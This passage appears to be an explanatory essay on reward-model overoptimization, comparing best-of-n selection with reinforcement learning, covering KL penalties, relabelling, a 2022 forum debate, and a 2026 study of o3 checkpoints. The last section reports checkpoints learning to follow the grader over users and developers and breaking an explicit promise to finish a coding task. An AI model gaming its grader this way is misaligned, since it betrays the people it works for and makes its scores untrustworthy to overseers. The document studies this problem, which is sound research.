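Gao and colleagues made a coarser version of this comparison by plotting average gold reward against average proxy reward for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The two curves look broadly alike, with gold reward rising and then falling in both. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, so its proxy reward has to rise more to match an early gain in gold reward from best-of-n, but it later peaks at a higher gold reward.

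The simplest form of the drift view predicts that the trained policy will do worse throughout. The larger early gap fits that prediction, but the higher peak does not. Perhaps the policy first learns features that raise the score without improving the response much, and later learns real improvements that could not be found by selecting among the initial policy's responses.

The comparison has a weakness, because policies with the same average proxy reward can have different score distributions. For example, if responses with proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 have gold rewards of 1, 2 and 0, a policy that always returns responses scoring 2 has an average gold reward of 2. A policy that returns 1s and 3s equally often has the same average proxy reward but an average gold reward of 0.5. Both policies can be produced by reweighting the same initial policy's responses by score alone. The two curves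 could therefore differ without any drift. They could also look similar despite drift, if it raises gold reward at some scores and lowers it at others.

KL divergence gives better evidence that drift took place. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. Without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning, but with the logarithm of n in best-of-n. The trained policy could have reached the same average proxy reward with a much smaller KL divergence if it had only reweighted responses by score, so most of the excess is probably drift. Since the gold curves stayed close, most of that drift seems to have done little net harm to gold reward.

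A full version of the test would draw thousands of responses per prompt from the initial policy, match the trained policy's responses to them by score, and compare gold rewards. This would work only where the scores overlap, and late in training the policy's responses may outscore all of the initial policy's.

### KL penalties and fresh labels

If distance from the initial policy caused the decline in gold reward, a penalty on that distance should help. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold reward. The penalty acted like stopping training early. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, so they left it out of their other runs. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

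A small KL divergence does not guarantee a small shortfall either. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the initial policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, other policies can reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. Their construction gives responses that score above a very high threshold t a total probability of c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, and the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If the extreme scores come from reward model error, gold reward barely changes. The construction depends only on the score, so it produces a shortfall of any size with almost no KL divergence and no drift.

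For collecting fresh labels, Gao and colleagues derive a prediction from the law they fitted to reinforcement learning,

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and β is now a fitted constant, not the price of moving. Gold reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1, and its value there is βd. The formula cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Suppose developers split the same distance into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

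R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Relabelling over k stages therefore adds βd log k to the predicted gold reward. At the distance where gold reward would peak with a single reward model, two stages give 1.7 times that peak and four stages give 2.4 times. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the stages become too short. Relabelling would not remove the part of the shortfall reflected in α, which they attribute to ordinary noise.

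The formula does not explain why fresh labels would help. They cover any new kinds of response the policy has learned to write, but also its highest-scoring familiar ones. Labelling the winners of best-of-n would provide information about high-scoring familiar responses without training the policy.

### The debate over training and selection

In December 2022, researchers argued on a web forum about whether training a model on human feedback risks worse failures than filtering its outputs. They were responding to *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, in which Buck (2022) saw no reason to think training was worse.

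A commenter called davidad made the opposing case. People approve of answers that look well reasoned even when they are wrong. In ordinary text, looking well reasoned correlates with being coherent and consistent with other information, and a language model inherits some of that correlation. Reinforcement learning can break the correlation because it pushes the model to look well reasoned by whatever means work, while filtering uses the correlation without changing it.

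Buck replied that, in theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ends at the initial policy with each output's probability reweighted by its score alone, and saw no general reason for this to produce more of these failures than best-of-n does. Any further loss would have to come from training that fails to reach this optimum.

Another commenter, Erik Jenner, described how that could happen. If a proxy X and a goal Y are jointly normal with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of, say, 0.7, picking the highest X out of 1,000 draws gives an average X of 3.24 and an average Y of 2.27. Training could instead shift the mean of X to 3.24 while Y still averages 0. The average proxy reward is the same in both cases, but the training doesn't improve quality.

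Sam Marks gave the thread a more detailed model, worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. In it, a language model mixes three abilities, whose shares add up to 1. The first makes text both true and persuasive, the second only true, and the third only persuasive. Their strengths average 1, 1 and 1.2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and their shares start equal. If training rewards persuasiveness and can change only the shares, the third ability ends up with a share of 1. Persuasiveness then averages 1.2 and truth 0. Best-of-4 sampling from the original mixture also reaches a persuasiveness of about 1.2, but with truth at about 0.9.

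Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, pointed out that the result depends on what the model can do. With fixed abilities and shares that add up to 1, the model cannot produce the distribution that filtering yields. With a KL penalty, the mismatch can arise only from such a limit. Marks was also sceptical that the example explains much of the overoptimization people observe, because best-of-n overoptimizes too but cannot do so in the example.

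Training can also have a disadvantage without drift. LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. Picking at random from the sentences with rewards above 99 returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. The exponential rule favours the extreme score so strongly that keeping the adversarial sentence below 1% of outputs requires a β of about 11,000. At that value, the best ordinary sentence is less than 1% more likely than the worst, so there is almost no optimization left.

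Rohin Shah suggested that selection may run into extremal Goodhart sooner than training, because selection can reach a high score only by taking more and more extreme samples, while training can change how the model produces its responses. Buck cited the similar curves from Gao and colleagues but doubted that they should change anyone's mind about the long-term situation.

The examples in this debate show that training can do worse than selection at equal proxy reward. How often this happens depends on what gradient updates change in a real network, which the toy models don't describe. The similar curves are more relevant, but they come from GPT-3 models that Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

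### Later checkpoints and their graders

More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a much stronger model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They asked how much a checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by the grader, the automated process that scores its outputs.

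Stating the grader's preference in the prompt might have looked like a test to the model, so the researchers changed its beliefs through further training. They made two copies of each checkpoint and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

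| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader over users or developers also rose during the run, though more on some than others. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict in the documents was between two parties other than the grader.

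The policy clearly changed during training in a way that matters for Goodhart's law. A policy that adapts its answers to its beliefs about the grader comes close to adversarial Goodhart, which Gao and colleagues did not expect to see in their own models. Its high-scoring responses could differ in quality from the initial policy's responses with the same scores.

Højmark and colleagues did not compare gold reward at equal proxy reward, and they had no best-of-n baseline. The early checkpoint already followed the grader to some extent, so selecting its highest-scoring responses might also have made such behaviour more common. The rising trend is therefore compatible with drift, but part of it could come from reweighting a tendency that was already there. The researchers had also installed false beliefs in the model, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of how often it breaks promises in normal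 use.

Best-of-n selection affects only the responses it picks, and its effect ends when developers stop using it. A tendency learned in training stays in the weights and can appear on tasks that no reward model scores. Collecting fresh labels on the policy's responses, the usual remedy for drift, may also fail to remove it. Where the grader rewards what the developers intend, a policy that follows the grader gives the same responses as one that follows the developers' intentions, so labels on those responses can't distinguish the two policies.
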